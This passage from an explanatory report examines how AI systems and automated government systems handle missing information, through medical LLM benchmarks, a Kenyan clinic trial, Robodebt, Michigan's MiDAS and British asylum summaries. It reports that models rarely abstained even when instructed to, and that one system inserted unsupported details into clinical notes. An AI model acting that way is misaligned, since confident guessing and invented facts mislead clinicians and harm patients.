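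The deletions were crude, and the 50 replies came from only 33 different messages. Of these messages, 24 stopped in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered after the cut, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. One ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini 3.5 Flash noted that the message seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and answered. The judge counted this as a failure, though many doctors would probably have done the same.

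When Afrasyab looked only at replies to clinical questions with a real gap, the difference between the model judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points. This suggests that the faulty deletions did not cause the judges' leniency. But Afrasyab, the study's only author, decided which questions had a real gap and was also one of the three people in that majority. The judges and clinicians roughly agreed on the 12 replies to messages that ended at a natural point (79% against 83% and 75%). These messages are closer to what patients actually leave out, since a patient who forgets to mention a drug doesn't stop mid-word, but 12 replies are too few for a firm conclusion.

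The two clinicians also disagreed with each other about 13 of the 50 replies. Afrasyab suggests that both may have applied a reasonable standard, with one preferring that the model ask before giving advice and the other accepting conditional advice. A hospital would have to choose one of these standards before it could measure whether a model meets it.

### Real hospital records

Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used real, unabridged patient records in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. American hospitals employ trained staff to answer hundreds of questions about each heart patient for a national registry. The researchers gave 232 of these questions and the records of 25 patients to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for simpler questions, the older Claude Haiku 3.5. They told the models to answer when confident and decline otherwise.

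The models declined only 43 of 4,214 times (1%), and about 9% of their responses were wrong. Before the test, two trained abstractors had sorted the questions by how much interpretation they needed. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient received a drug or had a particular event | 62 | 96% |
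| Whether the patient has a condition, such as diabetes | 41 | 95% |
| Administrative details, such as names | 18 | 94% |
| Laboratory results and measurements | 10 | 90% |
| Clinical interpretation, such as the reason for a procedure | 22 | 77% |
| Timing of events, such as arrival at hospital | 4 | 62% |

The models declined harder questions more often, but not nearly often enough. They declined 0.2% of the questions about drugs and events and 4.9% of those about timing, where more than a third of their answers were wrong. They gave the correct arrival time for only 5 of the 25 patients. Their answers to some questions that look easy were also unreliable. Accuracy was 100% for high blood pressure but 68% for an earlier heart attack, which is one of the facts a doctor would want about the woman with chest pain.

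Matheson and colleagues suggest that the models guess because training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for admitting doubt. The models almost never abstained, even though they had the option and were instructed to use it, so adding such an option may not help much.

Most of the difficult questions involved conflicting or scattered information rather than missing information. The arrival time, for example, may differ between the ambulance handover and the nurse's notes. The abstractors could usually work out the answer, and they agreed with each other about 98% of the time, though this average includes many easy questions. Declining to answer would have been safer than answering wrongly, but reading more carefully would have been better still. The timing figure also comes from only four questions, and all four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which ran the study.

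*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark with 750 cases based on patient records. Besides "yes" and "no", a model can answer that a case is indeterminate, either because data are missing or because the case is medically ambiguous. The distinction is useful because a phone call may supply missing data, while an ambiguous case needs a doctor's judgement.

### Is the failure shrinking?

Language models seem to be getting better at noticing missing information when someone explicitly asks them whether they have enough. In the test with pairs of cases, GPT-5.5 made almost no errors at its maximum reasoning setting. The agent that Vera Zúñiga tested, which ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.5, also rarely answered too early.

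Afrasyab's study also included an easier test, in which the models answered 300 exam questions without the description of the patient. The prompt told them that one option might say there was not enough information, but they still chose a medical answer 9–22% of the time. A missing description is easier to notice than a missing detail, so this result is hardly comparable with the far lower 13% detection rate in MedAbstain. On another set of exam questions, the models chose a medical answer 86–92% of the time, but many of those questions made sense without the description, so answering them was often reasonable.

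There is much less evidence that models have improved when nobody raises the possibility that information is missing. Reasoning alone may not be enough. With the plain prompt, the reasoning models o3-pro and DeepSeek-R1 got only 39% and 52% of the undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench right. Reasoning may have helped more with the pairs because the prompt told the models that one case was determinable and the other was not, so they didn't have to consider on their own that information might be missing.

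No one seems to have published a rerun of ClinDet-Bench, MedAbstain or the registry study on the newest models, so comparisons over time have to rely on different tests. Some of the apparent progress may come from easier questions or more lenient judges. A model's settings also matter as much as which model is used. A hospital that switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning to get faster answers would lose most of the improvement seen with the pairs.

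## When should a system ask for more, and when should it hand the case over?

A system should answer if it is likely enough to be right, given the harm an error would do and the burden of having a person decide. It should ask for a missing fact if the likely benefit of a reply outweighs the effort and delay of asking. Language models do neither reliably. In experiments, some asked for more information when there was nothing left to find out, and others stopped asking before they had enough. The outcome also depends on the person who receives the flag or the case, because people ignore many valid alerts and can assume that nothing is wrong when an AI system raises no flag.

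### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and handing the case to a person costs 10. The units could be pounds, minutes or some measure of harm, because only the ratio matters. If the system has a chance *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*) × 100 on average, which is less than 10 only if *p* is above 90%. In general, the system should answer only if

*p* > 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of a wrong answer)

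A system should hand a case over when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from handing over. This rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that recognise characters and let them reject a character instead of guessing. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 100 and handing over means a loss of 10. If the system has an 80% chance of being right, answering has an expected loss of 20, so it should hand the case over. If a wrong answer meant a loss of only 40, the system should answer, because it would need only a 75% chance of being right.

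Errors usually differ in severity, so each possible answer needs its own confidence threshold. Suppose the penalty is 500 for wrongly sending a patient with chest pain home, 20 for wrongly keeping her in for tests, and still 10 for a handover. The system should then send her home only if its confidence in that answer is above 98%, but it can keep her in if its confidence is above 50%.

The rule also assumes that the system's stated chance of being right is correct, which is doubtful for patients with thin records.

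### What a question is worth

Now suppose the system can ask for a missing fact at a cost of 2, and a reply would raise its chance of being right from 80% to 97%. If no reply comes, it hands the case over.

| Course of action | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Hand over now | 10 |
| Ask, get a reply and answer | 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5 |
| Ask, get no reply and hand over | 2 + 10 = 12 |

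If the chance of a reply is *r*, asking costs 5*r* + 12(1 − *r*) on average. This is less than 10 if *r* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Where handing over is the best alternative, the rule is to ask if

*r* > cost of the question / (cost of handing over − cost of the errors that remain after a reply)

At night, a small clinic may have nobody to hand the case to. The system can then only ask for more information or answer without it, which carries a loss of 20. In that situation, a question is worth asking if the chance of a reply is above about 12%.

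Replies also vary in how much they help. Suppose half of them would raise the chance of being right to 99%, and the other half would leave it at 80%. The system can read the reply before it chooses, so it would answer after a helpful reply and hand the case over after an unhelpful one. Asking would then be worthwhile if the chance of a reply were above 44%. A designer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the question is useless, because the average is 89.5%, just below the 90% threshold.

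A question is useless if no possible answer could change what the system does, even if asking it takes little effort. The bounds check on medical scores skips such questions for this reason.

### A file in another town

If the missing fact is in a paper file in another town, somebody has to find and send the file while the patient or claimant waits. If this effort and delay count as a loss of 6 instead of 2, asking is worthwhile only if the file turns up more than 86% of the time. At a loss of 7 or more, asking is never worthwhile, even if the file is certain to come. If the archive finds two files in three, asking is worthwhile only when the loss is below about 4.7.

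Delay is often the main drawback of asking for more information, and how much it matters depends on the case. A file that arrives tomorrow is no use to a doctor who has to decide tonight whether a woman with chest pain can go home. A benefits claimant may be able to wait two weeks if her payments continue, but not if they stop and she has no other income.

If the caseworker needs the same file, the office still has to get it after a handover. The handover then costs 16, with 10 for the caseworker and 6 for the file. Under these assumptions, the office never loses by having the system request the file before handing the case over.

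A system should often ask for the specific fact it needs rather than the whole file. A clerk in the other town could photograph one page and send it within minutes, which might bring the cost back down to about 2. The request should cover everything in the file that could change the decision, since a second request would mean another wait.

### Decide, ask or hand over

In early tests, language models did poorly when they had to ask for missing information. *MEDIQ*, a 2024 benchmark, turned medical exam questions into conversations in which a model started with part of a case and could question a simulated patient. Telling the models to ask questions made their clinical reasoning worse. Adding a separate step that estimated the model's confidence and decided whether to ask again improved accuracy by 20.3%, but the models still did better when they had the whole case from the start.

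A newer experiment, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), let models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for more information and handing the case to a doctor. Each model saw 200 records, made by showing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts about each of 50 invented patients. The model was not told how many facts were hidden. If it asked for more, it saw a list of the hidden questions, chose one and got the true answer. It then had to give a diagnosis or hand over the case.

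The three models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, did not all choose the same action for 137 of the 200 records (69%). In the most common disagreement, Qwen asked for more information while the other two gave a diagnosis. Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of the records once it had three-quarters of the facts. Qwen asked for more in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts, and in half when it had every fact. With every fact, Gemini asked in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. A hospital that switched from one model to another could therefore see a very different workload, even if the two were equally good at diagnosis.

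Asking for more information can be reasonable even when a system has the full record, since a real patient can nearly always tell a doctor something else. But a system that does so half the time needs an outside limit on its questions. The models' settings also differed, as GPT had its reasoning mode off and Yang and Wu did not control this setting for the others.

To find out whether Qwen chose its questions well, Yang and Wu replaced each chosen question with one drawn at random from the same list:

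| After one reply (105 records) | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68% | 57% |
| Gave the right diagnosis | 44% | 38% |
| Right, when it gave a diagnosis | 65% | 67% |

Qwen seemed more likely to decide after its own questions than after random ones, but even that result is only borderline significant (p = 0.052), and the gain in right diagnoses could easily be chance. In 24 of the 105 records, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. In the other 81, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. With only one random draw per record, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no good reason to think that Qwen could identify which fact it needed.

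The 65% figure is more worrying. With the costs used above, a system should give a diagnosis only if it is more than 90% sure, so Qwen should have handed over many more of these cases. Its instructions did not include any costs, so it could not apply this rule.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same records with only two choices, to decide or to abstain. Their results allow a rough comparison using the same costs:

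| Qwen on 200 records | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Total cost | 3,830 | 4,130 |

The total penalty is 100 points for each wrong diagnosis, 10 for each record without a diagnosis and 2 for each question that got a reply. Being able to ask raised Qwen's penalty slightly, because it made many fewer right diagnoses and almost as many wrong ones. Handing over all 200 records would have added up to 2,000 points, about half the total for either version. Without the option to ask, Qwen would be worth using only if the penalty for an error were less than about 4.3 times the penalty for a handover.

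The patients were invented, and nobody had established the best action for each record. Still, the comparison suggests that adding "ask" to a model's options is not enough. It would be safer for ordinary code to apply the cost rule, using an estimated chance of being right that the hospital has checked on its own patients.

### Do models know when they have enough?

Yang and Wu allowed only one question, so their experiment could not show whether a model stops asking too early when it needs several facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard and from Google DeepMind, tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. They built 5,251 problems for which a program can identify exactly which missing facts would settle the answer.

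Some of the problems are logic puzzles. The model is given a few of a person's traits and rules such as "anyone who is jittery and worried is pleasant", and has to find out other traits before it can say whether the person is pleasant. Other problems follow the decision trees in clinical guidelines. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has arm pain. The model asks where it is worst (the hand), whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no) and whether a finger catches painfully when it bends (yes). Together, the answers point to trigger finger.

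On the logic puzzles, the models almost always detected that something was missing, labelling only 0.6% of incomplete problems as complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. When a puzzle needed two more facts, their answers were too low about four times as often as too high. Being asked how many facts were missing probably helped them detect the gaps, because it suggested that there might be some.

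The models were worse at identifying *which* facts they needed. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the puzzles that needed two facts, or in more than 20% of those that needed three. Telling them how many facts they needed helped only modestly. The models solved the puzzles when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so poor reasoning about a complete problem was not the cause.

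A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. When the first question wasn't useful but the second was, 12 of 14 models got enough information at a rate within 5 percentage points of their rate when the first was useful. For the hardest puzzles, the number of questions a model went on to ask predicted success better than the quality of its early ones.

Models also tended to do better when they asked one question at a time and read each reply than when they asked the same number all at once. On the clinical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even if the model eventually got every fact. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination to do next depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic.

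Asking one question at a time suits a bedside conversation, where the next question takes a few seconds, but it suits a benefits office badly if each question is a letter and each reply takes two weeks. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and say that unequal burdens would make the choice a decision under a budget. An office that works by post would probably do better to send one letter covering every fact that might matter, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. By phone, it could ask one question at a time.

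The study also explains why a system's final accuracy is a poor test of its questions. On the *MEDIQ* cases, one mid-sized model got 60–70% right from the opening information alone, so a system could score well without asking anything useful. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) report that their system, MedClarify, reduced diagnostic errors by about 27 percentage points by asking follow-up questions, compared with a model that answered at once. The improvement shows that more information helps, but not how much the choice of questions contributed. Measuring that would require a random baseline like the one in Yang and Wu's study.

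### Questions about a draft note

In American hospitals, specialists check doctors' notes for gaps and send the doctors written questions, partly so that the hospital can bill correctly. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Amazon, tested whether a language model could do this for notes that software drafts from recorded visits.

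They first looked for the causes of missing facts in draft notes from 3,000 real primary-care visits:

| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's existing record | 33% |
| The doctor saw or measured it but never said it aloud | 32% |
| Somebody said it, but the drafting model left it out | 15% |
| The speakers took it for granted or referred to it vaguely | 11% |
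| The doctor used everyday words where the record needs a precise term | 3% |
| The software misheard it | 1% |
| Other | 6% |

A language model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. Based on them, asking the doctor seems to be the right remedy for only about half of the gaps. The system should look up a dose that is already in the patient's record and reread the transcript for a fact that is already there, because both are less disruptive than asking someone.

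The system drafts a note, asks one question of at most 20 words, gets an answer of at most five words and updates the draft. It can repeat this up to a set limit, or stop earlier if it finds nothing worth asking. On the real visits, allowing five questions raised the share of facts in the draft only from 46.9% to 48.8%. According to the team's breakdown, short answers from the doctor could have supplied roughly another quarter of the facts. The system seems to have used only about a third of the questions it was allowed for notes, so it may have stopped too early, as the models did on Huang and colleagues' puzzles. It also had no direct way to know about an examination that nobody mentioned.

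Questions helped more with billing codes, raising the score from 31 to 44 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong codes. But a language model played the doctor answering the questions, and it could see the correct codes and their descriptions, though it could not quote the codes. A real doctor would be less helpful and might not answer at all.

Of the 21,309 rounds of question and answer on the real visits, 1,834 (9%) made the output worse. In 39% of those, the question was about something already settled. In 40%, the reply added nothing new, but the system rewrote the draft anyway and damaged it. Cohen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a system should leave the draft alone after an empty reply. In 32%, the reply added a detail, such as a side of the body or a dose, that nothing in the visit supported. If a hurried doctor did the same to get rid of a question, a false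 fact would replace the gap in the record.

Simple questions, answerable with a yes, a no or a single fact, produced nearly all of the improvement in how complete the notes were. Billing codes needed harder questions with several options. A clinic that cares mainly about the notes could therefore ask only questions that a doctor can answer in a few seconds.

### What people do when the AI abstains

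Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to a handover, but people make mistakes too. Designers often estimate how well a handover will work by assuming that people decide as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians.

The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can all cause, sometimes together. They had to decide which of three treatments each patient needed. They did three cases without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the AI showed its prediction for all three diseases. For the rest, it withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers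 only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was one of those it would withhold:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, or that the diseases the AI did name may have come to mind more easily. The first explanation would mean that clinicians applied the missing-equals-normal convention to the AI itself, even though they had ticked a box confirming that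 a patient with no prediction for a disease might or might not have it.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, though it would have to affect missed treatments but not unneeded ones. When the AI abstained, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments, and those who had not missed 13 points more. This suggests training might help, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as the experienced group including more physicians.

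The system in the study performed better than a real one could, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. It withheld every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would let some through. Only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right.

This affects when a designer should have a system hand cases over. Clinicians were wrong in 38% of decisions when working alone and 45% after a handover. Suppose another system is wrong 40% of the time on some group of cases, and all errors are equally serious. A designer using the 38% figure would hand those cases over, while one using the 45% figure would let the system answer, even before counting the clinicians' time.

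Handing a case over doesn't always make people less accurate. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes experiments with wildlife-conservation data in which people judged more accurately when they knew that the AI had handed over the decision but did not see its prediction. The AI in those experiments showed either everything or nothing, so people never saw a partial list that they could mistake for a complete one. The two studies suggest that a system should withhold a doubtful prediction but state clearly which questions remain open.

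### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool of this kind on real patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version of the tool, AI Consult, in which the officer had to press a button and choose a type of feedback, such as feedback on gaps in the history and examination. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically.

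*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o checks each part of the record when the clinical officer finishes it, then returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell icon that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

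Getting the alert colours right took a lot of work. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests sensibly. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered one too. The tool's requests for history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how the clinics work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the tool from asking for history its clinics don't normally collect and tests they don't have.

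The timing of alerts also mattered. When the team tried checking the record only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Later, many alerts arrived too late because responses were slow, until engineers got the average response time below three seconds.

Penda then gave the tool to a random half of its officers and compared 39,849 visits. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda brought in coaching, had respected colleagues promote the tool, and showed each officer how they compared with the others. The share then fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

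Doctors reviewed the visit notes without knowing which officers had the tool. They judged that officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool encourages longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what officers wrote down rather than in what they asked or did. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in it.

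The alert colours matched the doctors' judgement for history, diagnosis and treatment. The doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with green. But for the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. So the tool's alerts about tests, which are often requests for more information, did little to help officers tell which gaps mattered.

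A later randomised trial gives better evidence on whether patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,347 patients of 103 officers. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The officers' notes were clearly better with the tool.

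Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which covered all kinds of problems, including missing facts. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Bad advice therefore explains little of the failure to follow it. Officers had no extra incentive to use the tool, and the earlier study suggests that coaching could have helped.

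One officer says she would have missed a baby's heart defect without the tool (Michigan Public, 2026). In the earlier study, a baby with a low oxygen level died after several red alerts to give oxygen and check the baby's breathing again. Nobody knows whether the officer in that case saw them, because at that stage the alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

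### What a useful flag contains

Someone who receives a flag faces the same choice as the system did: decide now, find out more or pass the case on. To choose well, they need to know which fact is missing, whether it could change the decision, and how to get it and how long that takes. Without the second, they can't judge what a reply is worth, and without the third, they can't judge what it costs. For the woman with chest pain and for the heating grant in the earlier example, the flags might look like this:

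| | Chest pain | Heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Troponin unknown: no result in this record | Partner's income unknown: the box is blank |
| Could it change the decision? | Yes. Her HEART score is between 2 and 4, so her risk could be low or moderate | Yes. Above £900 a month, the household does not qualify |
| How to get it | Take blood now, and ask whether another hospital has tested her today | Check the tax authority's record, or phone the claimant |

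The word "unknown" matters because of what Jabbour and colleagues found. "Heart failure: not assessed, could be present" is harder to mistake for good news than a blank or "the model defers to you". The second row would also help a designer decide how intrusive a flag should be. A gap might justify a pop-up if it could change the decision, but otherwise its flag should be unobtrusive.

The third row should name something the reader can do. Penda had to remove requests for tests its clinics could not perform, and a flag likewise should not send a clerk to a file that has burned. If the system has already asked and had no reply, the flag should include that, so that the next person doesn't send the same letter again. The flag also needs a deadline and a named person to decide the case if the fact hasn't arrived by then. Otherwise, an unanswered request can leave a claimant waiting indefinitely.

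None of these studies compared such a flag with a simpler one, so the design is based on the cost rule and on how people reacted to other messages. A clinic could test it cheaply by giving staff old cases with known outcomes, half with the full flag and half with only the name of the missing fact. The clinic should count the treatments that staff miss as well as their overall accuracy, since missed treatments were the errors that remained when the AI abstained.

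## What has happened when government offices automated decisions on partial files?

Government offices in Australia and Michigan used automated systems that turned mismatches in people's files into debts and fraud findings, very often wrongly. Both systems followed fixed rules chosen by officials, and those rules caused most of the harm. Newer systems summarise asylum interviews or collect evidence for veterans' claims. Staff still make the decisions, but the systems can omit facts that staff then don't look for. An American system that can grant claims but never refuse them has done better, although its letters explain its decisions badly.

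### How an office differs from a clinic

A hospital that is missing a troponin result can take blood and soon have one, but a government office that is missing proof of last year's earnings has to find an existing document. The office usually expects the applicant to supply it, and the payslip may be with an employer that has since closed.

Government offices also use the file to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit. Doctors will treat a patient with an incomplete record based on what they know, but a claimant who can't prove her income may get nothing or have to repay money she has already spent.

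An office must also decide what to do when someone doesn't answer its letter. It can refuse the claim, decide on the facts it has, or treat the silence as a sign of guilt. Silence on its own is weak evidence of guilt because, while some people who don't answer have something to hide, others have moved, can't understand the letter or never received it.

### Robodebt: an average in place of payslips

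Australia's Robodebt scheme checked whether people on benefits had been overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the average with each fortnight's report. If the two differed, it could generate a debt automatically.

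By law, a person's payment for a fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The annual figure doesn't show earnings for each fortnight, so the system used an average instead. This is a form of imputation, and the system used it to decide what an individual owed.

Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and spends the other half on benefit, earning nothing. Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$300 in a fortnight (the real rule is different).

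| | 13 fortnights off benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit per fortnight | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit based on the average | Not on benefit | A$350 |

Averaging makes it look as if the office overpaid her by 13 × A$350 = A$4,550, but she owes nothing. The tax office's total and her reports are both correct. They don't conflict, because she earned all the money in fortnights when she wasn't on benefit and had nothing to report.

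The bounds check from an earlier section would have exposed the problem. If the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the annual total alone is compatible with an overpayment of anything from zero to the whole A$7,800 she received. She might have earned all the money while off benefit, or all of it while on benefit. That total cannot determine the decision, and the average gives only one point in the range.

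The annual total can still help the office decide whom to ask. Suppose she had been on benefit for all 26 fortnights and had reported no earnings, but the tax office had a record of A$26,000. She must then have earned something she didn't report, so she was certainly overpaid. Under the same rule, the overpayment could be as little as A$600, if she earned everything in a single fortnight, or as much as A$10,300, so the office would still need her payslips to work out the amount.

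Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be assessed wrongly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, and had thought at the time that officials couldn't possibly have used it.

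Once the system had generated a debt, the recipient had to disprove it, often by finding old payslips and bank statements. The scheme began in 2015 and went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some of the documents were about four years old. People with casual jobs were the most likely to be wrongly accused, and they probably had the most employers to contact for records.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. In 2019 the government consented to a court order stating that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

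The failure lay in the policy, which treated an estimate as proof and left the recipient to find the missing evidence. The program divided by 26 correctly. A more sophisticated program could have estimated the pattern of someone's earnings from those of similar people, and would probably have been closer on average, but individuals would still have been charged on the basis of an estimate.

### Michigan: a mismatch treated as fraud

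Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to process unemployment claims. The state was short of money after the financial crisis. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024).

MiDAS was also rule-based. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), which programmed the system, when two sources disagreed about an important fact, MiDAS could stop payment and open an issue that established an overpayment and, where applicable, a fraud penalty. It also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict.

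In a 2015 account reported by Michigan Public, a lawyer explained where many of the conflicts came from. Claimants chose from fixed answers on a form, with no real space to explain their situation. The employer then got a separate questionnaire. Employers pay for most of the unemployment system through a tax, so they have a reason to contest claims. If the two sets of answers differed, the lawyer said, MiDAS assumed that any fraud was the claimant's.

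That assumption overlooks that when a worker and an employer give different reasons for the end of a job, either may be wrong. Even if the worker is wrong, the cause may be a misunderstanding or a badly worded form, whereas fraud requires intent. A questionnaire might have settled both points, but only if the claimant saw it. Michigan Public reported in 2016 that the state's Auditor General had found that many people did not respond because they were never notified of the fraud findings against them.

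Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. That figure applies only to the cases reviewed, though it is usually quoted as the system's error rate. The review found at least 20,000 false accusations, which suggests that it covered around two-fifths of the flagged cases. The error rate for the rest could have been different.

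The Auditor General also looked at appeals, in which judges upheld only 8% of the findings of misrepresentation (FOX 17, 2016). The other 92% includes findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so it doesn't show that 92% of the accused were innocent. People with a good case were probably also more likely to appeal. Still, the two measures have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the system was usually wrong. Penalties could reach four times the original sum, and the people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

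MiDAS had a serious software fault. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that it had trouble importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. In many of these cases, the missing fact may have been in the agency's older files. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that the system ran for close to two years without active human oversight.

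Fixing the import would have prevented some of the false accusations. But when a worker and an employer gave different accounts of the same dismissal, the rule would still have counted the difference against the worker. Programmers could have designed the system to flag missing data and withhold the accusation.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages, into a short document for the caseworker. Even when the transcript contains every fact the caseworker needs, the summary can leave some out.

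The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which caseworkers with AI summaries spent 23 minutes less time reviewing transcripts on average, a reduction of 32%. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and judged that 9% were inaccurate or missing information. A sample of the decisions showed no clear difference in quality between caseworkers with and without the tool.

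The specialists removed the bad 9% of summaries before any caseworker saw them, so this result gives little evidence of how the tool would perform without them. Even with those summaries removed, 23% of users who answered a survey were not fully confident in what they read, though only 26 people responded. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

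All asylum caseworkers got the Home Office's AI tool for summarising interviews in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, but its main figures come from ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised a doubt went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

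In the sample, 22% of the summaries failed the first review and 15% failed the second. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rates are probably between 17% and 28% for the first review and between 11% and 20% for the second. Both are above the pilot's 9%, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the standards seem to have changed.

The new standard may even be more lenient about missing facts. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this is not enough to fail it. Suppose an applicant said that police had detained her twice, and the summary mentions one detention. The summary could still pass, because everything in it may be consistent with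 the transcript.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's estimate that the 203 sampled summaries were about 0.3% of the cases processed in those months. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough failure rate, however many summaries there are. The problem is that nearly all summaries now go to caseworkers unchecked, whereas in the pilot specialists caught bad ones before use.

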